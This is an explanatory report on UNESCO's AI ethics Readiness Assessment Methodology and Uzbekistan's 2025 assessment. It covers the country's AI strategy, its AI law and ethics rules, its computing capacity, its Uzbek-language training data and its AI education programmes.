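# UNESCO's Readiness Assessment of AI Governance in Uzbekistan

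## What the assessment is and how Uzbekistan carried it out

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and working procedure for judging how prepared a country is to apply UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and in the Recommendation its member states agreed on how governments should handle AI. Uzbekistan carried out the assessment with UNESCO, whose main partner was the country's Ministry of Digital Technologies. Officials heard preliminary results in August 2025, and a UNESCO expert presented the main conclusions in Samarkand that autumn.

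### The Recommendation and its legal force

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted the Recommendation in Paris on 23 November 2021. States apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow. It is not a treaty, and UNESCO has no power to enforce it. Under its closing provisions, nobody may read the text as replacing or altering a state's existing obligations under international law. A government that has ratified a human rights treaty therefore remains bound by that treaty when it buys a facial recognition system.

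The Recommendation is voluntary but fairly specific. It covers eleven policy areas, from data to health, and much of it concerns the state's own use of AI. UNESCO wants governments to set a procedure for public authorities to assess the ethical impact of AI systems, with external review. Authorities should examine their existing and planned systems and prohibit any use that would violate human rights obligations. Where a state acquires AI for law enforcement, welfare or health care, oversight bodies such as an independent data protection authority should monitor the effects. Harm should be investigated and redressed, and a person or legal entity, never the AI system, must always bear final responsibility. UNESCO also encourages national AI strategies, but in softer terms than it uses for these measures.

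Few governments could do all of this at once. In paragraph 49, UNESCO recognises that countries will be at different stages of readiness and undertakes to develop two tools. The RAM is meant to help "interested Member States" find their position at specific moments, so an assessment needs a willing government. The Ethical Impact Assessment is a method for examining AI technologies themselves. UNESCO also describes readiness as "a dynamic status", so a single assessment shows a country's position only at the time it is carried out.

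Later paragraphs set a general standard for monitoring AI policy. States should do it credibly and transparently, use both numbers and qualitative evidence, and involve all stakeholders, including vulnerable people. The RAM is one of the tools UNESCO offers for this purpose, so it is fair to hold a national assessment to the same standard.

### What the RAM is for and who receives the results

UNESCO launched both tools in Prague in December 2022 and set out the first in its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). UNESCO's secretariat wrote the initial draft, which more than twenty experts then revised in five subgroups, one for each "dimension" of the assessment: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure.

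An assessment produces a country report, which describes the country's position on each dimension and includes a roadmap of recommended changes. The report is mainly for the government, which is meant to use the roadmap to build institutions and improve its rules. UNESCO also uses the results to decide what training and advice the country needs. The report then goes to stakeholders within the country and, through UNESCO's online observatory on AI ethics, to the public.

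UNESCO states that the assessment's aim is "not to rank countries against each other", though it allows comparisons on particular topics so that governments can learn from one another. It also hopes the evidence will prompt governments to invest in their weak areas and collect data where they have none.

### The model procedure

An annex to the methodology contains a plan for running the assessment. UNESCO wrote it for its own field offices and calls it an example only, which each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget. The plan has seven steps:

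1. UNESCO selects a country, either after consulting its field offices and headquarters or at the country's request.
2. UNESCO secures high-level political support, so that government agencies will cooperate. At the same time it forms a National Stakeholder Team, ideally with members from UNESCO, the country's national commission for UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, universities, civil society and the private sector.
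3. A local consultant or partner organisation may coordinate the team and put its members' contributions together. A member of UNESCO's headquarters staff supports them and, if they need it, so does an independent international expert in AI ethics.
4. A launch event follows, at which senior officials show their backing, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones.
5. The team may hold a mid-term workshop to look for gaps. It may also have to go back to the senior officials at this point for data that it has struggled to obtain.
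6. At a concluding workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider set of stakeholders and hears their comments. UNESCO also introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment, for the team to consider adopting.
7. UNESCO and its partners circulate the final report within the country and publish it on the observatory, with a roadmap that UNESCO has designed in consultation with the government.

A government may then ask UNESCO to reassess it and to track its progress on the roadmap, and UNESCO keeps the documents from the earlier round for that purpose. The annex sets no date for a second assessment, so whether one takes place depends largely on the government.

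### What happened in Uzbekistan

UNESCO already had a relationship with Uzbekistan before the assessment. The country joined in 1993 and has had a UNESCO office in Tashkent, its capital, since 1996, according to the state news agency UzA. In 2022 the two sides signed a cooperation programme that runs to 2026.

It is less clear when the assessment began. An undated UzA article, which also mentions events of 2025, describes the study as under way but gives no starting date. The earliest dated accounts are from 25 August 2025, when the project's steering committee had just met at the Ministry of Digital Technologies. The committee already had preliminary results, so the work must have started some time before.

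IT Park's *Artificial intelligence readiness assessment in Uzbekistan* (2025), a notice from the country's state-backed technology park, lists four speakers at that meeting: Bobur Khodjaev, head of the Presidential Administration's department for financial technologies, digitalisation and AI; Oleg Pekos, First Deputy Minister of Digital Technologies; Sara Noshadi, UNESCO's representative in Uzbekistan; and Elyor Maksudov, a director for startups and investment. The presence of a senior official from the president's staff suggests that UNESCO had obtained the political backing its model plan calls for.

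The committee reviewed the work so far and the preliminary results on all five dimensions. It then agreed to involve stakeholders more closely, adjust the schedule if necessary, and prepare for a second committee meeting and an event at UNESCO's General Conference. UzDaily's *Ministry of Digital Technologies and UNESCO Present Preliminary Results of AI Readiness* (2025) gives much the same list, but describes the stakeholder step as "expanding the circle of participants", which suggests the committee thought participation was too narrow. Neither account specifies whom the committee hoped to bring in.

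The meeting served roughly the same purpose as the mid-term workshop in UNESCO's plan. The committee's place in that plan is less clear, because the annex provides for a National Stakeholder Team but no steering committee. In neighbouring Kazakhstan, the consultant's duties include setting up a multidisciplinary national steering committee, according to UNESCO's job description *NATIONAL CONSULTANT FOR CONDUCTING THE AI READINESS ASSESSMENT IN KAZAKHSTAN*, but the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Implements UNESCO Best International Practices in Artificial Intelligence* announces a National Stakeholder Team. The Uzbek committee could be the stakeholder team under another name, or a smaller body above it. Neither IT Park nor UzDaily lists the committee's members.

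The event went ahead at the General Conference, which Samarkand hosted from 30 October to 13 November 2025. Kodirova (2025), in *Statement submitted by Uzbekistan*, told a United Nations panel a few days later that it was the first session outside Paris in more than forty years. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, UNESCO's international expert on the project, presented the assessment's main conclusions at the event. Yuldoshev, in *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed*, a report for the newspaper *Xalq so'zi*, credits the research to "international and national experts" but does not name the national ones. The audience came from government bodies, international organisations, academic institutions and the AI profession. Neither this list nor either account of the August meeting mentions civil society groups. Some may have taken part, but there is no public sign that they had the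 role UNESCO's plan gives them.

The available accounts disclose almost none of the findings. IT Park and UzDaily name the fields that had preliminary results but do not report the results. Yuldoshev's article comes closest to a conclusion when it says that Uzbekistan continues to carry out systematic reforms for the large-scale adoption of AI. Most of the rest of the article lists government measures under a presidential decree, with targets for investment and new laboratories, but does not link any of them to a UNESCO recommendation.

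The coverage is also unclear about what the assessment measured. UNESCO defines readiness as the capacity to ensure that people design and use AI ethically. Yuldoshev describes it as preparedness to adopt AI, and UzA as readiness to integrate AI into education, science and public administration, although UzA adds that the study should help schools use AI safely and ethically. A country can be ready to adopt AI without being ready to ensure its ethical use. For example, a ministry might be able to introduce an automated benefits system in every district within a year but have no office where a person wrongly refused a payment could appeal.

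The Ministry of Digital Technologies and UNESCO continued to cooperate after the Samarkand presentation. On 10 March 2026 their officials discussed an international forum on AI ethics planned for Tashkent that September. Dunyo IA's report on the talks, *Uzbekistan and UNESCO agree on preparatory measures for International Expert Forum* (2026), does not mention the RAM or a country report. This omission reveals little about the assessment's progress, since the talks were about the forum, but the Samarkand presentation remains the last publicly reported step of the assessment.

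### The government as partner and subject

The Ministry of Digital Technologies, which is responsible for the national AI strategy, hosted the committee that reviewed the assessment. The assessment questionnaire covers that same strategy, including whether it has a budget, an implementation plan and arrangements for monitoring. UNESCO also wants the team to identify obstacles to good policy and counts "specific political challenges" among the possible causes, so an official on the team might have to describe a superior's failings in writing.

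There are still good reasons for the arrangement. Much of the information exists only inside ministries, and UNESCO cannot compel anyone to share it. Officials are also more likely to act on a roadmap they helped write than on one they receive from abroad. A study by outsiders alone would be freer to criticise, but it would probably be less informed and might well be ignored.

The drawback is that the government has some influence at nearly every stage. It supplies data and people, it can comment on the draft, and the roadmap is supposed to reflect its priorities. UNESCO also has reasons to stay on good terms with the government. UzA reports that their joint education projects since 2018 are worth more than $13 million, and Uzbekistan was about to host UNESCO's General Conference while the assessment was under way. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, but it makes the procedure's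 safeguards important.

The most obvious safeguard is the consultant, but the methodology is not quite consistent about the role. In the main text, UNESCO says an "independent consultant/ research organization" will conduct the assessment, with support from the stakeholder team. In the annex, the stakeholder team leads, and a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate it. A researcher who gathers the evidence and writes the report has much more freedom than a coordinator who assembles what ministries send in. The annex also has no rule on who chooses the consultant or what happens if the government disputes a passage in the draft.

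Other protections depend less on one person. Many of the figures come from public international datasets, which a ministry cannot easily alter to look better. Academics and civil society groups on the team can object to flattering answers, and people outside the team can do the same at the concluding workshop. Publication is probably the strongest protection, because anyone can then compare the report with the country's laws and statistics.

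The clearest evidence of outside involvement in Uzbekistan's assessment is Dilhac's role as international expert. Accounts of the project offer little other evidence and identify neither an implementing partner nor a source of funds, so an outsider cannot tell whether the people who drafted the answers were independent of the ministry. By contrast, when UNESCO (2026) announced the launch of India's report that February, it named the government bodies involved, the implementing partner, Ikigai Law, and the foundation that had supported the work, so readers know whose independence to examine.

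## What the methodology asks and how it reaches a judgement

The RAM questionnaire begins with five general questions about how a country governs AI. UNESCO asks whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation, for example through a national AI ethics commission, and whether it has identified sectors that need rules or strategies. The team must also name the ministries in charge and describe the main obstacles to AI policy. The remaining question is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. This matters because someone who does not know that software assessed their benefit claim has little reason to challenge the result.

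### The five dimensions

The rest of the questionnaire consists of indicators, each of them a question or a statistic.

The legal dimension consists almost entirely of questions, which cover AI policy, data protection, data sharing, procurement, freedom of information, due process, online safety and the digital skills of officials. UNESCO asks whether the state has a special approval process for buying AI systems and, if it certifies vendors, whether it checks ethics as well as technical quality. On accountability, it asks whether regulators or courts can request information about an AI system's inner workings.

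In the social and cultural dimension, the team records the gender gap in internet use, public trust in AI, and whether there is online material in all the country's official languages to train AI systems. UNESCO reasons that very similar people may build systems that reflect only part of society. Narrow data can have the same effect. UNESCO (2025) reported in a submission to a United Nations commission that farming tools in Senegal that learned only from urban, French-speaking regions did not work well in rural areas. This dimension also covers environmental policy, health and cultural heritage.

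The scientific and educational indicators include research spending as a share of GDP, AI ethics publications per head, and whether schools and universities teach the technical and ethical sides of AI together. They also include the number of "Kaggle grandmasters", the top competitors on a data science website.

The economic dimension consists mostly of statistics, such as the share of job advertisements that require AI skills and the amount companies spend on AI services. Its main policy question is whether the country has a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market. The technical dimension covers internet use, access to electricity, the number of data centres, participation in international AI standards, and the quality of government data.

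Much of the economic and technical material measures a country's capacity to build and use AI. UNESCO includes it because a country needs a domestic industry to develop systems that suit its population, and it needs infrastructure to spread them beyond a few places. This emphasis may be one reason the Uzbek press treated the assessment as a study of readiness to adopt AI.

### How the indicators work

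For a qualitative indicator, the team usually starts by checking whether a law or policy exists. It gives the name and a link or, if there isn't one, explains whether the government is preparing one. UNESCO then asks more detailed sub-questions. For a data protection law, these cover whether people can delete their data, whether sensitive information such as health records has special rules, whether victims of a violation can obtain compensation, and what mandate any data protection body has.

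UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed the law's efficacy, and repeats the question more than twenty times across the questionnaire, on subjects from AI strategies to policies on cultural heritage. It wants the team to look beyond "existence or non-existence", which is sensible, since a government can pass a good law and never enforce it. But the question covers only whether an evaluation exists, and the RAM has no test of its own for whether a law works, such as a review of complaints or court cases. If nobody has evaluated a law, the team can report that and add whatever else it knows, but it may have little basis for judging the law's effects.

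Most quantitative indicators come from outside datasets. Data on internet use comes from the International Telecommunication Union, data on access to electricity from the World Bank, and data on AI publications from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). UNESCO can fill in many of these figures in advance, and the country can update them.

The quality of the sources varies. The cybersecurity score comes from Comparitech, a consumer technology website, and one of the data centre indicators relies on a Google spreadsheet. UNESCO names no dataset for some other indicators. For example, a team has to count AI ethics conferences itself to work out the number per head, and UNESCO does not define what qualifies as one.

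The economic dimension also contains a plain error. UNESCO uses the industry code "SIC 62" once for securities and commodity brokers and once for computer programming, so two teams could follow the instructions carefully and report on different industries.

### From answers to a country report

The team uses the answers to write an account of where the country stands on each dimension and what it is already doing. UNESCO provides no points, weights, pass marks or other formula for turning the answers into a result, and the country does not receive an overall score. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023) bases its first section, an overview of the country's laws and institutions, on the questionnaire.

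Cambodia's report is an example of how the methodology presents its findings. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), a summary in the OECD's policy database, credits the country with taking part in regional talks on AI governance and working on data protection and cybersecurity laws. It also notes that Cambodia has no final national AI strategy. The summary describes what is in place and what is missing, but does not give a percentage score for overall readiness.

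UNESCO tells teams to distinguish between gaps caused by a lack of resources, a lack of capacity and political obstacles, because each may need a different response in the roadmap. For example, if a regulator has legal powers but no technical staff, another law will not help much.

Results from other countries show how a finding can lead to a recommendation. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a global average of roughly 44%, and UNESCO draws on such findings to recommend investment in education and retraining. In Chile, the assessment found that ministries coordinated poorly on data quality and governance. The government later worked on a technical standard for open data and relaunched its national data portal. UNESCO presents these steps as following the assessment, but the sequence alone does not show that the assessment caused them.

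UNESCO says it does not rank countries because it wants them to learn from one another. This probably has a practical advantage too, since officials may be more candid about a weakness if it will not lower their country's rank.

Unlike the RAM, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* scores and ranks countries. Its methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), acknowledges that the scores reduce complicated legal and social conditions to summary measures and that different methodological choices could change the rankings. Neither the index nor the RAM directly measures whether policies are effective, so adding scores to the RAM would not by itself solve this problem.

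Research on African countries also gives some support to UNESCO's use of written answers alongside statistics. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) examined Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola. It concluded that existing readiness assessments described these countries' situations poorly and recommended more qualitative analysis of national strategies and governance.

### A worked example: Uzbekistan's AI strategy

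UNESCO asks about a country's national AI strategy in particular detail, with ten sub-questions (2.2.1.1.1 to 2.2.1.1.10). The table below uses public documents to apply them to Uzbekistan's Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030. It is an illustration, not UNESCO's result.

The main source is an unofficial English translation of the resolution that approved the strategy and its action plan, *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (President of the Republic of Uzbekistan, 2024). The other is an OECD database entry that Uzbekistan's national contact point submitted, *The Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030* (OECD, 2025). An answer is "documented" if the resolution or its annexes support it, "self-reported" if it depends on the contact point's statement, and "missing"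 if neither source has the information.

| Sub-question | Illustrative answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has anyone assessed the strategy's efficacy? | No | Self-reported |
| 2. Does it have an ethical component? | Yes, mainly a commitment to write rules later | Documented |
| 3. Did a diverse team create it? | Unknown | Missing |
| 4. Did its creators consult stakeholders? | Possibly | Self-reported |
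| 5. Does it refer to AI's impacts on human rights? | Barely | Documented |
| 6. Does it have a detailed implementation plan? | Yes, up to 2026 | Documented |
| 7. Does a dedicated body lead implementation? | Probably, but several bodies share responsibility | Documented |
| 8. Does it allocate money to its measures? | Partly | Documented |
| 9. Does it require AI impact assessments before deployment in certain domains? | No | Documented |
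| 10. Does it provide for monitoring and evaluation? | Yes for monitoring, only partly for evaluation | Documented |

The government's contact point listed expert, stakeholder and public consultations, but the OECD's form groups the design, implementation and monitoring of a strategy together. The answer therefore does not show whether the government consulted anyone before the strategy was finished.

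The government commits to developing ethical guidelines, and under the action plan the Ministry of Digital Technologies must submit draft rules to the Cabinet of Ministers by January 2026. The strategy sets out no ethical principles. The only mention of human rights is in the same part of the action plan, which requires officials to study international experience of protecting "human interests and rights".

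This coverage is thin given how the government plans to use AI. The strategy includes biometric checks on school attendance and shop cameras that identify customers and analyse their behaviour. A separate task in the action plan covers the security of personal data, but the strategy does not discuss how these systems could affect privacy or lead to discrimination.

The resolution also does not require an impact assessment before anyone deploys AI systems. The nearest provision is an "expert evaluation" of AI systems by the Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Economy, a state body under the ministry. The resolution does not specify what the Center should examine, or whether it must do so before a system is used. The evaluation could cover effects on people, or it could be only a technical check.

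The strategy does better on implementation. Its action plan has 21 tasks, all with responsible bodies and most with deadlines, but it covers only 2024 to 2026. It is less clear who leads the work. Lapasov (2024) told the United Nations in *Letter dated 27 December 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Uzbekistan* that the Center was in charge of all aspects of implementation. Under the resolution, the digital minister is personally accountable and the prime minister has been asked to oversee progress. The contact point named the ministry together with other interested ministries.

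The ministry receives an interest-free loan of $50 million for five years from January 2025. The action plan does not divide this money between its tasks, so it is unclear whether the work on ethics, for example, has a budget. A full answer would also cover later funding decisions. Xinhua's *Uzbekistan aims to rank among top 50 countries in AI readiness* (2026) reported a proposal for another $70 million to expand computing infrastructure.

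The last sub-question covers two activities, monitoring and evaluation. There is a basis for monitoring, because a government commission must regularly review the priority projects and the strategy has numerical targets for 2026, 2028 and 2030. The commission must also arrange procedures for evaluating the social and economic effectiveness of projects funded by the loan, but the resolution has no equivalent provision for evaluating the strategy as a whole.

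Some monitoring does take place. UZA's *Sunʼiy intellektni rivojlantirişda qanday çoralar körilmoqda?* (2026) reports that the digital minister told the lower house of parliament on 24 November 2026 that work had begun on more than 100 AI projects. That figure is useful for checking progress, but an evaluation would also need to establish whether the projects improved services or harmed anyone.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

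The sub-questions are valuable because checking only whether Uzbekistan has a national AI strategy would produce a "yes" and miss the lack of an impact assessment requirement. The answers still depend heavily on the team's judgement. One assessor might accept the brief reference to rights as a "yes" on human rights, while another might reject it because it does not address AI's impacts. UNESCO sets no threshold, so a careful report needs to quote or describe the evidence behind each answer.

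The questionnaire is long, and UNESCO accepts that teams may not be able to answer everything, but it asks for enough information to cover every category. If a country is missing from an international dataset, its team may use local figures, even if they are not fully comparable. This is reasonable for a national diagnosis, but it makes comparisons between countries less reliable.

Some of the suggested sources are also old, including school test results from 2018, a gender gap report from 2021 and a survey of attitudes to AI from 2022. Opinions about AI in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, are a poor guide to public trust now. UNESCO allows countries to update the figures, so the team can manage this problem by looking for newer data and giving the year of each statistic.

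Self-reporting is harder to correct, especially when the government is both a partner in the assessment and its subject. Within the questionnaire, UNESCO mainly addresses this by asking for the names of documents and links to them, so that readers can check what a law contains. Links help less with questions about who took part in drafting a strategy, because the government may have published nothing about that.

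The questionnaire's entries are not weighted, although a missing remedy for people harmed by AI is presumably more serious than a low position in an online learning company's skills ranking. UNESCO wants the roadmap to reflect each country's priorities, and fixed weights would make that harder. Without them, emphasis is left to judgement, and the report could give a serious legal gap less space than a new computing centre.

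The RAM is also difficult to use for comparing the policies of different countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) makes this criticism, describing the RAM as a diagnostic process rather than a fixed rubric. The description is fair, but the objection is serious only if someone wants to use the results as a ranking. The same flexibility could also make it hard to compare assessments of one country over time. If a second team interpreted the questions differently, an apparent improvement might reflect the new team's judgement.

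The questionnaire is about four years old, and parts of it now look dated. It does not mention generative AI, general-purpose models or AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Its measures of computing capacity include the number of data centres and the distance to the nearest one, but not the number of specialised AI processors. In July 2026, Uzbekistan put $24 million of computing equipment into operation at an existing government data centre, according to UZA. This would not change the country's data centre count.

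Many of the older questions still apply to newer systems. For example, a person needs a way to challenge a harmful decision whether it came from a simple scoring program or a large language model. UNESCO also tells teams not to feel constrained by its sub-questions and encourages them to add useful details, so a team can cover newer systems, but nothing in the questionnaire specifically prompts it to.

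UNESCO has recognised that the method needs work. In its 2025 submission, it reported that the RAM was under way in more than 70 countries and that a project funded by the Patrick McGovern Foundation included "refining the methodology" and synthesising completed assessments. It does not appear to have published a revised questionnaire since.

None of the accounts of Uzbekistan's assessment identifies the version used, but it was very probably the 2023 questionnaire, perhaps with local changes. The Uzbek team already had preliminary results in August 2025, when UNESCO was still describing the refinement as current work. The five fields that IT Park lists also match the dimensions of the 2023 edition, but this is weak evidence, because UNESCO could revise individual questions without changing the dimensions.

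## Uzbekistan's laws, institutions, infrastructure and society on the points assessed

Public documents contain answers to many of the RAM's questions about Uzbekistan, but these answers are not UNESCO's findings. The assessment team may have reached different conclusions with information from inside ministries. Uzbekistan's AI law, binding ethics rules and new government computing equipment all date from 2026, after UNESCO's expert presented the assessment's conclusions in autumn 2025.

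### Law and institutions

When the assessment took place, the main legal protection was the Law on Personal Data of July 2019. It gives people rights over their data and limits fully automated decisions that have legal effects, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *Adoption of AI in the Private Sector in Uzbekistan* (2025). Organisations must register their databases of personal data with the state and store Uzbek citizens' data inside the country. The study also found that the law does not expressly require organisations to report data breaches or to build data protection into their systems from the start, both of which European Union law requires.

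The Cabinet of Ministers and the State Personalization Center regulate personal data. The Cabinet is the government and the Center is a state body, so neither seems to be the independent overseer that UNESCO's Recommendation calls for.

There is little evidence on enforcement. UNDP cites a member of parliament, Shahnoza Kholmukhamedova, who reported 1,129 illegally processed AI-generated items online in 2023 and 3,553 in 2024. The figures cover items found, not investigations or penalties, and more thorough searching may explain part of the increase.

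The AI law was still a bill during the assessment. The lower house adopted it in its third reading on 12 August 2025, according to Daryo's *Uzbekistan to curb personal data misuse through artificial intelligence regulations*. The steering committee discussed the assessment's preliminary results about two weeks later. The Senate approved the bill on 1 November, the Tashkent Times reported, and it became law on 21 January 2026.

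The law amends existing legislation rather than creating a comprehensive AI code. Its main safeguard is that nobody may make legally significant decisions about human rights and freedoms based solely on an AI system's conclusions, according to gov.uz's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government summary. The word "solely" leaves room for weak compliance, because an official who approves every automated recommendation after a few seconds has arguably not relied on the system alone.

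The law also penalises people who use AI to process or spread personal data unlawfully. The government summary lists confiscation of equipment and a fine of up to 41.2 million soums. Rajabbayeva, in *Uzbekistan Enacts Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also lists arrest for up to 15 days, which the summary does not mention. The summary lists no penalty for an official who lets an AI system make a decision alone.

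It is also unclear whether AI-generated content must carry a label. The bill required this in April 2025, and Asia-Plus' *Uzbekistan to penalize abuse of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) reported in November that the Senate's text did too. Presidents normally sign the text parliament approved, so the duty is probably in force, but the government summary of the signed law does not mention labelling.

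#### Two sets of ethics principles

Uzbekistan has binding ethics rules and a separate set of non-binding ethics recommendations, with much the same principles in both.

Uzbekistan's binding ethical standards for AI came later than planned. Kun.uz's *Gov't to adopt ethical standards for AI* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Abdulla Aripov announced in January 2025 that the country would adopt them that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Uzbekistan* records that the Ministry of Digital Technologies consulted on a draft only from 2 to 12 December 2025. This gave small charities and companies little time to find the draft, understand it and respond. The Ministry of Justice registered the rules on 14 March 2026, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Approves Ethical Standards for AI Use*, and they took effect on 17 June.

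The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rules as a ministerial order with binding duties for developers, implementers and users. Developers and operators must prevent bias, protect personal data, explain a system's limits and risks, and ensure that people make the final decisions, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan introduces ethical guidelines for AI use* (2026). The ban on relying on AI alone also covers health care, including diagnosis and treatment choices. Neither Kun.uz nor UzDaily mentions an inspection system or a specific penalty for breaking the rules.

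The non-binding document is *Recommendations for ethics in the use of artificial intelligence technologies*, which is on the government's ai.gov.uz platform and has no date. It covers everyone who develops, introduces, regulates or uses AI in Uzbekistan, but applies only "as a set of recommendations". Its eleven principles include several practical requests:

- Users should know when they are dealing with an AI system and when one has made a decision or recommendation.
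- Ordinary people, not only specialists, should be able to understand a decision about them.
- Organisations should assess in advance whether a system is necessary, what risks it carries and how far its effects reach.
- Developers should be open about their algorithms, training data and possible biases, within the limits of security and intellectual property.
- A person should remain accountable for every significant decision.

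The document also includes instructions for organisations to obey the law and not to process personal data unlawfully. These are binding only because other legislation imposes them. The rest of the document is advice, even where it uses the word "must".

Some of the most useful material is only in this non-binding document, if the press accounts of the binding rules are complete. Neither Kun.uz nor UzDaily lists proportionality (which covers whether a system is necessary at all) among the binding principles or mentions a way for people to object to a decision.

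#### Redress, procurement and responsibility

In the English version of the ethics recommendations, people have a "right" to object to incorrect, biased or unjustified decisions and to ask the relevant authorities for a review. The Uzbek version is slightly weaker and refers to an opportunity to do so. Neither version names the authorities or sets a deadline for a reply.

A fine under the AI law would not compensate that person either. Ordinary civil law might allow a claim for damages, but the published summaries of the AI law do not describe one. The Ombudsman's Office, which protects human rights, may eventually be able to help. In August 2026 it completed a two-day training course that covered how people can challenge decisions involving AI (UNDP, 2026). The training helps prepare the office for such cases but does not give people a procedure for making complaints.

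UNDP's 2025 study found that public procurement was too rigid for small AI trials and recommended AI-specific guidance. In November 2026, members of parliament proposed creating a single register of AI software products by 1 February 2027, with a live connection to the state procurement portal. UZA, which reported the proposal, does not mention whether products would have to pass an ethical check before being registered.

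Responsibility for AI is concentrated at the top of the state. The Presidential Administration sets strategy, and the Ministry of Digital Technologies is both the main digital regulator and the operator of state AI projects, according to two companies' market map, described in UZA's *O‘zbekistonda sun’iy intellekt ekotizimining ilk xaritasi taqdim etildi* (2026). The Central Bank makes rules for banks and payment systems that use AI. The ministry's two roles could make coordination easier, but the ministry may also have to judge its own projects.

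UNDP also mentions a planned presidential agency for AI, which could change this division of work. The AI law clarifies the powers of an "authorized state body", but the government summary does not name the body or list its powers. Public accounts clearly show that the main rules exist, but not who checks compliance or how often anyone is penalized.

### Computing, connectivity and language data

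UNDP's 2025 study found that Uzbekistan had no shared national system for high-performance computing, that the national cloud platform was delayed, and that companies depended on foreign providers.

The government has since bought computing equipment. Besides the $24 million system that opened in July 2026, it runs a small health care cluster with 16 Nvidia H200 processors, which are specialised AI chips, and has signed an $8 million contract for servers for health and education projects. These figures come from the digital minister's report to parliament, as published by UZA. The article does not give the number of processors in the $24 million system, so its capacity is unknown.

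Computing capacity still appears to be scarce. The June 2026 market map counted about six data centres in the country and concluded that demand for computing was growing faster than supply. It also listed cybersecurity among the least developed parts of the AI sector. Gorgona AI, one of the two companies behind the map, sells AI systems that run on a customer's own equipment, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to weaknesses in cloud computing and security.

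UNDP judged in 2025 that Uzbekistan's broadband was insufficient for large-scale use of AI, but the passage gives no figure. Even a national average would not be enough to judge access, because fast connections in Tashkent could raise the average while village clinics remained poorly connected.

Uzbekistan's national portal for open government data grew from 24 datasets from four organisations at its start to 10,423 from 159 organisations by August 2025, according to UNDP. The number of datasets is a poor measure of how useful the portal is for AI, because many were out of date or in inconsistent formats and developers had to spend time cleaning and labelling them.

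#### Uzbek and the minority languages

Uzbek has much less training material than English. According to the market map, the largest open collections of Uzbek speech contain hundreds of hours of audio, compared with tens of thousands for English. This shortage probably makes it harder to build reliable voice services, which matter most to people who have difficulty reading or typing.

There is now far more written material. By November 2026 the state had assembled a national corpus of Uzbek text for training and testing language systems. It contains 6.5 million documents, 6.1 billion words and 20 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. That is more than three tokens per word, probably partly because Uzbek builds long words from many suffixes, which software designed mainly for English tends to split into small pieces. The same text generally takes more computing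 power to process when it is split into more tokens.

Uzinfocom, a state technology company, had already trained its Muxlisa language system on five billion Uzbek words, according to UNDP's study. UZA does not report whether the new corpus includes that material, where the documents came from, or whether universities and small companies can use them. Access could matter as much as size, since startups told UNDP in 2025 that they had to build their own datasets.

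The RAM includes questions about material in all of a country's official languages. In Uzbekistan this should include Karakalpak, which has official status alongside Uzbek in Karakalpakstan, an autonomous republic in the north-west. UZA's figures cover only the Uzbek corpus. Two private projects may do more for other languages. Tilmoch builds translation systems for Uzbek and "regional languages", and Tahrirchi is a platform for Turkic languages, which include Karakalpak. Neither UNDP nor UZA lists the languages these tools support. Tools for Turkic languages would not help with Tajik, an Iranian language that many people in Samarkand and Bukhara speak.

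More computing capacity is planned. Members of parliament called for 24 servers with 192 graphics processors by the end of 2026, and for a new cluster of more than seven exaflops in 2027. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but the figure depends heavily on the precision of the calculations, which UZA does not specify. The Ministry of Digital Technologies was also instructed to obtain a computing cluster for Inha University in Tashkent by 1 June 2026, according to Yuz.uz. The minister's November figures do not show whether the university received it. The purchases and the Uzbek corpus are documented, but there is no clear public account of who may use them or of what the state has collected in Karakalpak.

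### Access, public use and education

Relatively few people in Uzbekistan use generative AI, although the number is growing. According to the market map, 5.7% of the working population used it in the second half of 2025 and 7.2% in the first quarter of 2026. The map also cites a survey in which 64% of professionals used AI tools for at least part of their work. The higher figure suggests that the survey covered a much narrower group, and UZA gives no sample size or method.

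UNDP reported in 2025 that many people did not understand how AI services work or what they mean for privacy. This was a general judgement without survey figures, so it does not answer the RAM's question about public trust. Whether people use or understand AI also does not establish whether they trust it.

The clearest statement on unequal access comes from Ilhom Norkulov, First Deputy Minister of Economy and Finance. In a foreword to UNDP's study, he acknowledges gaps in digital literacy in rural areas and limited participation by women entrepreneurs and by communities outside the major cities. He does not say how large these problems are. UNDP recommends more applied AI education outside Tashkent.

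The state has run mass training courses for several years. One Million Uzbek Coders, a free online programme for people aged 13 and over, started at the end of 2019 and had about 500,000 students by 2021. Abduvaliev, an official at a state statistics institute, described the programme in a chapter written in 2024 for the International Science Council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2026), and thought Uzbekistan had too few research projects on AI.

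A newer programme, Five Million AI Leaders, began in November 2025, as the assessment was ending. Uzbekistan runs it with the United Arab Emirates and aims to give about five million pupils, students, teachers and civil servants a basic AI education by 2030. More than 1.6 million young people had received certificates by November 2026. That is fast progress, but a certificate for an introductory course is weak evidence of skill. UZA also does not break the total down by sex or region, so the figure does not show whether the programme is narrowing the gaps Norkulov described.

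Specialists with advanced AI skills are scarce. In 2025 few universities offered dedicated AI degrees, and most AI startups had to train junior staff for three to six months before they could contribute much. The market map still described the shortage as one of the sector's main constraints in June 2026. In October 2025 the government announced a 35% increase in state-funded university places in AI and related technical fields, according to the Uzbek president's website, but those students will take years to graduate.

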